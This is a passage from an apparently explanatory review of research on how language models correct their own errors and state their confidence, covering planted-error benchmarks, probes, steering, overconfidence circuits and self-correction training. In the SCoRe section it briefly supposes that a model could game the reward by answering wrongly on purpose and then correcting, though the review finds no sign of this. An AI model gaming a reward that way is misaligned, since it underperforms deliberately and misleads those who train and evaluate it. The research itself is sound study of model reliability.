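- 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1.
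- 1,313 grade-school mathematics solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake.
- 448 solutions to harder mathematics problems that contained real mistakes by language models.

Let $A_{\text{model}}$ be the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer despite an error in its own reply, and $A_{\text{user}}$ the share when the same error is in the user's message. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

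$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{model}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of the errors in the user's message and from 42.7% of those in its own reply, a blind spot of about 57% (1 − 0.427/0.997). Its blind spot was 33% and 34% on the other two sets, for an average of 41.4%. Fourteen open models that don't reason at length before answering averaged 64.5%.

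The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even when the absolute difference is small. On the harder mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 2% of the errors in its own reply and 18% of those in the user's message. Its blind spot was therefore 89%, but moving the errors to the user's message helped with only 16% of them, and the model failed on 82% in either position.

The two conditions also differ in whether the model has to say more. It has to reply to a user's message, but its own reply looks finished once it says "The answer is 3", and in Tsui's printed example the model ends its turn there. Some of the blind spot may be a habit of stopping after an answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the position in the conversation.

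Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, removed this difference by asking the model to check the work in every condition. They planted a wrong step in the model's earlier reasoning. In some conditions they added an identical copy, labelled as a user's message, a calculator's output or a note from the system's memory. They scored the model by how often it explicitly named and rejected the error.

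On mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B never did so when the error appeared only in its own reasoning. It did so in 60% of cases when a copy of the error was labelled as coming from the user, 87% when the label was memory, and only 3% when it was a calculator. GPT-4o's rate rose from 40% to 90% with the user label. At least one label produced a significant gain in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task, and the significant gains ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Each combination had only 30 problems.

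Here too, the label was only part of the cause, since the extra copy also drew attention to the error. In a separate test on Qwen2.5 72B, putting the copy in plain brackets or tags produced part of the gain, and the role label added the rest.

Chen and colleagues also found that models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the wrong step. A model can therefore stop relying on a false statement but leave it standing in its reply. This is still a failure for the reader, but the model has failed to retract the error rather than to detect it.

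Models do not always trust the assistant's text more than the user's. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pan and colleagues in which most instruction-tuned models favoured a user's statements over the assistant's about the same subject. The direction of the label's effect evidently depends on the task.

### Testing the cause

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples used in post-training, and tested this in several ways. One was to count correction words, such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hmm", in the training data. In five ordinary post-training datasets, including OpenAssistant and the Tülu 3 mixture, at least half of the examples contained none of these words, and 95% contained at most one. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 and 170. (A smaller reasoning dataset, s1K-1.1, had a median of zero.)

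The contrast is large, but the counts are crude because reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary replies and "But" often introduces something other than a correction. The counts also can't show that models fail to correct themselves because these words are missing.

A fine-tuning experiment comes closer to showing that. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B for two passes on 5,306 reasoning traces that contained errors and corrections. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics. The average blind spot fell by 76.0%. Each cell of the table gives the figure before training, then the figure after.

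| Planted errors | Recovered in the model's reply | Recovered in the user's message | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 14% → 62% | 80% → 68% | 83% → 9% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 2% → 36% | 65% → 56% | 97% → 35% |
| Harder mathematics | 2% → 23% | 18% → 30% | 89% → 21% |

The model became far better at recovering from errors in its own reply. Since the training was mostly on other subjects, it probably learned a general habit rather than new mathematics. But on two of the three sets it also became worse at correcting the user's errors, which shrinks the ratio too. Had its success with the user's errors stayed the same, the blind spot on trivial questions would have fallen to 22% instead of 9%. The traces may also have taught the model to keep writing after giving an answer, which would help with any error in its own reply.

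Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error and letting the model continue cut the blind spot of the 14 models by 89.3% on average, without any training. On the grade-school problems, the share of errors the models recovered from rose from 18% to 80%, close to the 88% for errors in the user's message. Adding "But" or "However" instead raised it to about 60%.

This is strong evidence that the models had the knowledge to fix these errors, but weaker evidence that "Wait" would improve replies in general. The word suggests that something is wrong, so a model might also abandon a correct answer when "Wait" follows it. This benchmark can't test for that because it contains only errors.

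The last test intervened inside the model. Tsui recorded the internal activity $h$ of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B at the final token of each of $N$ errors, once in the model's reply and once in the user's message, and averaged the difference:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{model}} - h_i^{\text{user}}\right)$$

Subtracting a multiple of $d$ while the model processes an error in its own reply moves its internal state towards the state it would be in if the user had made the error. Subtracting $5d$ raised Llama's recovery rate on grade-school mathematics from 2% to 31%, compared with 65% when the error was in the user's message. It raised Qwen's rate from 19% to 61%, compared with 90%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on these problems, and adding a multiple of $d$ reduced Llama's few corrections to almost none.

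The intervention therefore closed about half of the gap in each model. The direction came from the grade-school errors, but it also helped Llama on the other two sets, so it represents something more general than one type of mistake. On the trivial questions, however, raising the multiple from 3 to 5 cut Llama's recovery rate from 49% to 27%. At the higher multiple, the model sometimes produced the marker that opens an assistant's turn before it made a correction, as if it were responding to its own reply.

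Adding "Wait" barely moved the models along this direction, so it must work in some other way. Tsui suggests that the models learned in pretraining that such words come before a second look. If so, a model can correct itself while still treating the text as its own.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Nearly all of these results concern mistakes that someone else wrote and presented as the model's own. A model that can add would rarely write that 1 + 1 is 3, so it isn't surprising that it can see the mistake when a user makes it. But a natural error comes from the model's own knowledge and reasoning, which may well produce it again.

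Tsui also collected errors that three models with seven or eight billion parameters had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them in the user's message. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the dataset. On one dataset, they caught 6–10% of the errors, or 10–13% when the hardest competition problems were excluded.

The table compares these results, per hundred errors, with the averages for the 14 open models on planted errors. The comparison is based on the assumption that a model that recovers from an error in its own reply would also recover from the same error in the user's message.

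| Errors | Recovered in the model's own reply | Recovered only in the user's message | Recovered in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, trivial questions | 50 | 41 | 9 |
| Planted, grade-school mathematics | 18 | 70 | 12 |
| Planted, real mistakes on harder mathematics | 20 | 42 | 38 |
| The model's own mistakes | 0 | 4 to 11 | 89 to 96 |

The middle column shows the part of the failures that a change of role and position can explain. This is more than four-fifths for the trivial and grade-school errors, about half for the real mistakes on harder problems, and at most about a tenth for a model's own mistakes. Attributing an error to somebody else helps less the more the error resembles one the model would make.

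The last row is an imperfect measure of ignorance. Its first figure is zero because Tsui selected only errors that the models had left uncorrected. This excluded any mistakes they had made and fixed along the way, so the sample is weighted towards the ones they couldn't fix. A model may also fail to correct a user for reasons other than ignorance, such as reluctance to disagree. Tsui therefore treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models knew enough to catch. Even that bound is slightly too high, since a model that answers a question a second time will sometimes get it right by luck.

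*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) also tested natural errors and found somewhat higher figures when models reviewed their own wrong answers without outside help. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors and a Claude model 29.1%. A DeepSeek model, the most accurate of the three at 94%, corrected only 16.7%. This ordering would make sense if ignorance were the main obstacle, since the few errors a strong model makes are likely to be ones it can't recognize. But the DeepSeek rate is also unreliable because it is based on so few errors.

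Some natural errors do disappear when the model's earlier text is no longer in its context. Zhang and colleagues took false claims that GPT-4 had made to justify a hasty "yes" or "no" and showed them to it in a new conversation, where each was easy to check by itself. GPT-4 rejected most of them. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real conversation in which a user asked for code using one method of grouping data and later asked for another method. With its earlier reply in context, the model kept a setting that suited only the first method, which introduced a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct code.

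Moving a review to a new conversation does not always help a model find errors, even planted ones. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 planted errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts. Reviews in a new session found 27% of them, and a single review in the original session found 28%. The new session did slightly better on a score that also penalises false alarms, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study is small, and Song excluded one run because its records could not be verified. Still, it suggests that a strong model asked to look for errors may find them just as well when the work isn't presented as someone else's.

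How much of the model's stubbornness comes from role therefore depends on the kind of error. Role accounts for much of it when the model knows enough to see the mistake but has already committed to it, as with a slip in arithmetic or a hasty "yes". Most of the natural errors in Tsui's sample seem to be ones the model would make again from a clean start, and role accounts for little of the stubbornness in such cases.

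Whether an answer is presented as the model's or the user's probably affects the model's confidence in more cases than it affects its ability to correct the answer. A model can become less confident in an answer without knowing a better one, and such a shift appeared in both the ownership experiments and the code ratings. Presenting an answer as the user's is therefore a reasonable way to get a less inflated estimate of whether it is right. For most natural errors, finding the right answer still requires more reasoning or new information.

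## Where a stated confidence comes from inside the model

A model states lower confidence in an answer when that answer is moved from the assistant's turn to the user's, although the answer is no less likely to be right. The stated confidence must therefore depend on something besides the evidence for the answer. The model may have no good estimate of its own accuracy, or it may have one that its stated confidence doesn't match. In the second case, developers would only need to fix the link between the estimate and the stated confidence.

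### How researchers look inside

At each token, a language model holds a list of several thousand numbers called the hidden state, and each layer adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block processes what is already there. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from a hidden state $h$:

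$$\hat a = w \cdot h + b$$

Researchers build a probe for accuracy by recording $h$ for many questions, grading the model's answers, and fitting $w$ and $b$. They then test the formula on new questions. If it predicts accuracy there too, the hidden state contains easily extracted information about accuracy, though the model may not use it.

The logit lens takes a hidden state from an earlier layer and converts it into token probabilities the way the model does after its last layer. It can show, for example, at which layer "90" overtakes "30" as the most likely confidence rating.

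Researchers can test which parts of a model cause its stated confidence by intervening on them. They can replace a component's output with an average (ablation), copy a hidden state from one run into another (patching), or add a multiple of some direction to a hidden state (steering), as Tsui did with planted errors. If the stated number changes while the question and answer stay the same, the altered part helps produce that number.

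### When the model forms its rating

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model works out its confidence only when asked for it. Google's Gemma 3 27B was given a trivia question and its own answer, followed by a line break and a request for a confidence rating. The model reads from left to right, so its hidden state at the line break can't reflect the request.

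Steering at the line break still raised or lowered the rating. Replacing the hidden state there with one from a low-confidence question also lowered the rating for a high-confidence question. In a version with a shorter prompt, the researchers blocked direct attention from the last token before the rating to the question and answer. This changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control. Blocking that token's attention to the line break changed it in about 21%. The model apparently evaluates its answer as it finishes writing, stores the result and retrieves it when asked for a rating.

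The stored result is more than a copy of the token probabilities, which explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. But stated confidence wasn't better at identifying errors, with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the answer's average token probability. This model was reasonably well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.12, so chat models don't inevitably have a severe mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

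### Components that push the number up

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that inflate its confidence rating. They mainly used two chat models with three billion parameters each, one from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Llama 3.2. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced each wrong answer in the assistant's turn with the correct one and measured the change in the average logit for high ratings (70 to 99) minus the average for low ratings (0 to 30).

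They then selected the wrong answers for which this replacement sharply lowered the model's preference for high ratings, and traced the connections that carried the change. About 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, could reproduce at least 70% of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. The components that mattered were mostly in the middle and late layers. Eight of the ten highest-scoring components in Qwen, and seven of the ten in Llama, were the same on all three question sets.

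The researchers tried two interventions on the top ten components, ablating them and steering them away from the high-confidence direction. The table gives ECE on all questions, including those the model answered correctly. PopQA contains questions about people and things of varying fame, and NQOpen contains questions from Google searches.

| Model and questions | Unaltered | Ablation | Best steering strength |
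|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |

This is good evidence that the components help cause high ratings, but steering is less impressive as a repair. The steering strength in each row was picked for doing best on the same questions used to score it, which makes the method look better than it is. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to accuracy and leaves the model unchanged, gave a lower ECE in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report.

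Llama's improvement on PopQA was the most striking, but it may also have made the ratings much less informative. Raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Judging by its scores before the intervention, Llama was right about 20% of the time. A model with that accuracy that always stated 20% confidence would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16, so at the higher strength Llama may have been giving nearly every answer the same low rating.

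### Whether those components respond to the truth

In another test on Qwen, the researchers replaced the model's wrong answers with several kinds of text. For example, the model had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. The table gives the average change in the model's preference for high ratings over many such questions.

| Replacement | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|
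| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

The correct answer lowered the preference about as much as an absurd one did, largely through the same components. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components respond to the answer the model has committed to and are mostly insensitive to whether it is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) similarly proposes that stated confidence reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer. That would fit the higher ratings for answers in the assistant's turn.

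However, the researchers' choice of cases weakens this conclusion. They kept only questions on which the correct answer lowered confidence, where the model was unlikely to recognise the correct answer. When they separately traced the cases in which the correct answer raised confidence, they found an attention-heavy set of components that included none of the original top ten. The same model can therefore rate a correct answer above its own wrong one, but it does so through other components.

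### An accuracy signal that the rating does not follow

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models have a usable estimate of their accuracy but do not report it. They had each model answer each question 50 times, and trained a probe to predict the model's success rate from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe explained up to 55% of the variation in success on new questions. A second probe explained up to 85% of the variation in the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating.

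To compare the two signals, they measured the cosine of the angle between the probes' directions:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{|w_1|\,|w_2|}$$

The cosine similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, on a scale where 1 means identical, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite. Moving the hidden state along the accuracy direction would therefore hardly change the confidence probe's output.

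A cosine near zero doesn't prove that the two readings are unrelated. If two entries of the hidden state always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first will give perfectly matching results to one that reads only the second, even though their directions are perpendicular. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each signal and found an average angle of 76° to 80°, close to the 79° expected for random sets.

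The result also depends on how the directions are defined. When the researchers computed each direction as a difference between average hidden states (high minus low confidence, and high minus low accuracy), the cosine between the two reached +0.26 for a prompt that asked only for a rating. It fell as low as −0.63 for a prompt that asked for a rating and then a solution. They attribute the reversal to reasoning, which they say contaminates the confidence signal. But the second prompt asks for the rating first, so if the hidden states came from the end of the prompt, as elsewhere in the study, the model had not yet reasoned, and the difference must come from the prompt itself.

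They next built a steering direction from prompts that had led the model to state high or low confidence about the same question. Steering along this direction moved Llama's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%, depending on the strength and sign of the steering. For each new problem, they used the accuracy probe to choose a target confidence and steered the model's stated confidence towards it. Both ECE columns below are for mathematics problems.

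| Model | Ordinary rating | Steered rating | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar summarise this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, although the individual figures range more widely. Each steered rating is an average of 50 samples, so a single rating would be noisier.

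The improvement is also weaker evidence for a faulty link than it appears. A probe trained on marked answers supplied the target, and steering made the model state it. A program could have printed the probe's estimate directly. The experiment shows that the probe is informative and that the rating can be controlled, but it doesn't show that the model would have stated this estimate itself if nothing had interfered.

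### How much the internal signal contains

Other studies also show that probes can find information missing from stated confidence. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) found that estimators trained on hidden states can do substantially better than confidence ratings trained with reinforcement learning. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected that a calculation was using a corrupted intermediate result, while the stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final answer looked plausible.

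But a probe may learn something that is already visible in the reply. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that, for generated answers, ten simple features of the text predicted correctness at least as well as hidden-state probes. To rule out such cues, the paper used a task in which the model judges whether an ant following directions across a grid would finish at a proposed end point. The end point alone gives no clue to whether it is correct. The probe found information missing from the model's own judgement only on short paths, which the model could partly work out. There the probe scored 0.70 and the model's judgement 0.59, with chance at 0.50. On long paths, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54.

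Some errors may also be hard to detect from a model's hidden states. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something from training. When a false answer comes from a strong association learned in training, the hidden state looks much like that of a true one, and standard detectors fail. Tying the model's stated confidence more closely to its hidden states would not help with these errors.

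### Training the model to report its uncertainty

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained the link instead of steering it. They started with an eight-billion-parameter Llama chat model and used reinforcement learning with a reward algebraically identical to the calibration reward of Damani and colleagues.

ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The reported starting ECE is probably too low. Average confidence was initially 86.9%, about 52 points above accuracy, and ECE can't be smaller than that gap if both measures cover the same answers. The improvement may therefore be larger than reported. ECE fell from 0.408 to 0.119 in a separate summary of five question sets.

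After the training, the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The training did more than lower every confidence score, because the correlation between the model's stated confidence on a question and its success rate on that question also rose, from 0.18 to 0.52.

Guo and colleagues think that the original model already had the necessary information and that training changed how the late layers turned it into a confidence rating. Using the logit lens, they found that before training, both right and wrong answers ended up with high ratings. After training, the late layers shifted many wrong answers to low ratings. The model's token probabilities changed mainly at the digits of the rating and very little in the reasoning before it. At those digits, a general measure of similarity between the hidden states before and after training also stayed close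 to its maximum in every layer.

That measure summarises the whole pattern of hidden states, so it could miss a change along a single direction, which may be all that a confidence rating depends on. Patching the hidden state at the rating digits had almost no effect, while patching random positions in the reasoning had a larger one. This suggests that the information behind the rating is spread over earlier tokens, though Guo and colleagues treat the patching result only as supporting evidence. A change in the late mapping could plausibly explain their results, but they have not isolated it as the cause.

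They also trained a separate version to write a warning marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. This changed the late layers' hidden states much more. Based on their figures, averaged over six question sets, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 46% to 82%. The share of right answers with one rose from 3% to 36%, so the model expressed doubt more readily but often needlessly.

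### The default "can't answer" pathway

Whether a model answers at all seems to depend on a different mechanism. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable concept, and mapped how these features affected one another.

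The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, which promote replies such as "I apologize, but I cannot find a definitive record", so the model declines by default. If a name is familiar, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

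The mechanism misfires when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar. Inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. For a less famous researcher, Josh Batson, those features stayed inactive and the model responded that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

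A model's familiarity with a subject is a reasonable guide to whether it can answer a question about that subject, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned the particular fact. A model whose confidence came from familiarity would make confident errors about well-known people and decline to answer questions it can't answer about obscure ones.

The explanation is incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. A model may also decline for reasons other than ignorance. According to Anthropic's preliminary report *Circuits Updates* (2025), telling Claude Haiku 3.5 that it was a preschool student increased the activity of "I don't know" features when it was asked for the square root of 27, a question it could otherwise answer. This resembles the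 effect of the "incapable" training by Wu and colleagues.

Here post-training made the model more cautious. Without the chat format, Haiku continued a sentence about Batkin by saying he plays pickleball. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found directions in a base model that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar subjects, and the same directions controlled whether the chat version declined to answer. Post-training seems to have connected an existing familiarity signal to a new behaviour. If so, overconfidence after post-training may arise partly because this connection is too crude.

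### Comparing checkpoints

Most of these experiments examined finished chat models, so they can locate a fault but can't show that post-training caused it. Miao and Ungar found the perpendicular directions in a base model, which suggests that part of the gap existed before post-training. The base model's steering direction also worked on the chat version, moving Llama's average rating from 88% to 11%. The confidence direction therefore survived post-training, but the connection between accuracy and stated confidence may still have changed.

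Zhao and colleagues propose comparing the base, instruction-tuned and RLHF versions of a model. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 have the necessary public checkpoints. At each stage, researchers could train a new probe to predict the model's accuracy and ask the model for a confidence rating, using the same worked examples in the prompt each time. They could then measure how closely the rating follows the probe's estimate. They would also have to check that the probe predicts accuracy better than a method that uses only the visible text.

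| Effect of post-training | Probe's accuracy | How closely ratings follow the probe | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| It destroys the accuracy signal | Falls | Ratings lose their connection to accuracy | May rise |
| It breaks the link to the rating | Unchanged | Falls | May rise |
| It only raises ratings that already ignored the signal | Unchanged | Poor from the start | Rises |

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows that this kind of comparison is practical. It tested Olmo 2 7B at four training stages on a task that required recalling information from the prompt. Instruction tuning cut failures from 194 to 58 out of 400 and raised the probe's accuracy from 79% to 95%, while DPO and RL with verifiable rewards changed little. None of these papers reports the same comparison for stated confidence.

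Public checkpoints differ in training method and data. Separating the effects of the two requires training copies of the same base model on the same questions with different methods. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* used this design, but its copies all started from a chat model. Each trained model also has to be compared with the base model it came from. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) found that the concentration of internal activity, which might have looked like an effect of reinforcement learning, was mostly present in the base model.

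The final step would be to test whether RLHF inflates a model's stated confidence by changing the components that produce it. Researchers could copy those components from the instruction-tuned model into the RLHF model, then have both models rate the same fixed answers to the same questions. If the RLHF model's ratings fell to the instruction-tuned model's level while its accuracy signal stayed the same, the change to those components would be the cause. If the ratings stayed high, the cause would lie elsewhere in the model.

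## What step-by-step reasoning and self-checking change

In 2023, asking a model to check its work usually made its answers less accurate, although checking should help if the model has usable information about its own accuracy. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had four chat models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, with no outside help. The table gives accuracy on the first answer, after one review and after two.

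| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9%, 75.1%, 74.7% | 75.8%, 38.1%, 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5%, 91.5%, 89.0% | 82.0%, 79.5%, 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5%, 88.0%, 90.0% | 84.0%, 81.5%, 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0%, 43.5%, 36.5% | 64.0%, 37.5%, 36.5% |

Some earlier studies reported large gains from self-checking, but they stopped the review as soon as the answer matched the key. With this method, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA. Each question there has five options, so replacing each wrong answer with a random guess among the remaining options would have reached about 88% after two rounds.

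On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three-quarters of the time, but when it did change, it made right answers wrong more often than it corrected wrong ones, so stubbornness was not the main problem. The request to review an answer may itself suggest that the answer is wrong. Llama 2's default prompt, for example, asked it to report "any serious problems". With a more neutral request to verify the answer, its accuracy on GSM8K fell by 4 points in the first round instead of 18.5, but its accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell even further than with the default prompt, to 24%.

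Suppose a model is right with probability $a$ at first, abandons a share $b$ of its right answers and repairs a share $f$ of its wrong ones. Its accuracy after the review is $a(1-b) + (1-a)f$, which is an improvement only if

$$\frac{f}{b} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

Self-checking raises the accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time only if the share of its wrong answers that it corrects is more than four times the share of its right answers that it abandons. This required ratio rises with the model's accuracy, so more accurate models find it harder to improve this way.

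### Training a model to revise

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to teach models self-correction directly. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at competition mathematics problems. Before the second attempt, they told the model that its first might contain an error, but not whether it did. The last two columns of the table are shares of all problems.

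| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| SFT on its own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| SFT on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

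Supervised training failed in two ways. A model could learn to fix the errors in its training examples but not the different errors it made itself. It could also learn to keep its first answer unchanged, as the fourth row shows. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts also taught models to keep their first answers. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward either by fixing a bad first answer or by giving a good one and repeating it, and repetition is easier to learn.

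SCoRe, the researchers' method, has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt, while a strong KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's. The model can then improve only by revising. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total, leaving out the KL terms, is

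$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

If $\alpha = 2$, correcting a wrong answer scores 3, giving two right answers scores 2, giving two wrong ones scores 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one scores −1. A model could therefore score higher by deliberately getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it than by being right both times. There is no sign that the model learned to do this, because its first attempts were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus.

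On mathematics, SCoRe training raised second-attempt accuracy by 23 points over the untrained model. Most of the gain (14.4 points) came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. Better first attempts added 7.4 points, and correcting more wrong answers added only 1.2. On the programming test HumanEval, the share of problems where the model corrected a wrong first answer rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, which accounts for most of the gain there.

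Kumar and colleagues also trained a model with reinforcement learning on its first attempts alone. It scored 61.8% on its first answers and 59.4% after being asked to check them. Training only on first answers can evidently improve them without teaching the model to check them.

### Self-checking in newer models

Newer models often benefit from reviewing their own answers, even without special training. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested models from four developers and found gains on every benchmark when they pooled the results. The gains were largest on SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Reviewing removed about 66% of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy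 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%.

The results were much weaker on questions that the models could not easily check. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Haiku changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, the figures were 10.6% and 9.3%. In the word game Codenames, Haiku replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower.

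Some of the gains may come from extra computation. Huang and colleagues found that a majority vote over nine GPT-3.5 answers scored 88.2% on GSM8K, while a debate that also used nine responses scored 83.0%. Stav and colleagues compared the review with a single answer, not with a vote that used the same amount of computation. Voting is less likely to explain the SAT results, though, because the models corrected so many wrong answers and made so few correct ones wrong.

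### How reasoning models came to backtrack

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before its answer. Developers train models such as DeepSeek-R1 using RL with verifiable rewards, usually grading only the final answer. Suppose a model rechecks its work in one in ten replies to a problem, and those replies are right 60% of the time, while the others are right 50% of the time. The replies with rechecking get a higher average reward, so training makes rechecking more common, along with phrases such as "wait" that introduce it. Nobody needs to write examples of backtracking, but the model must already produce some by chance. Many smaller reasoning models learn to recheck their work through SFT on a larger model's reasoning.

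Most of the checking that reasoning models write out leaves their answer unchanged. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 replies to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models. They used another model to find where the reasoning first reached a possible answer, then tracked whether later checks changed it. More than 90% of these checks repeated the same answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The checks took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

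The 90% confirmation rate is not in itself evidence of reluctance to revise, because a good check should confirm a right answer. The accuracy gain is more informative. If a model's first answer is right 75% of the time, a gain of 3.5 points means that checking corrected a net 14% of its wrong answers. The method also leaves out any backtracking before the first complete answer, which may be where reasoning models correct most of their mistakes.

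Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned two chat models on step-by-step reasoning cut off after an answer had appeared once, twice, or up to six times, keeping the number of training tokens constant. Training on reasoning with six appearances instead of one raised accuracy by 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain and later corrections for only 0.3. Training on examples with more checking therefore made the models better at solving problems, but hardly better at correcting an answer they had already reached.

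### Better calibrated on questions that have answers

Long step-by-step reasoning seems to make models' stated confidence better calibrated. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their ordinary chat counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.129, while a reasoning model built on the same base had 0.042. Their accuracy was almost equal, at 71.8% and 72.7%, so greater knowledge does not explain the difference.

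The researchers stopped the reasoning models partway through their working and found that calibration improved steadily as the working went on, which didn't happen in the ordinary models. They then had GPT-4.1 remove parts of one model's working and asked the original model for its answer and confidence again. The table gives the results on TriviaQA.

| Working left in view | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
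| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the final assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

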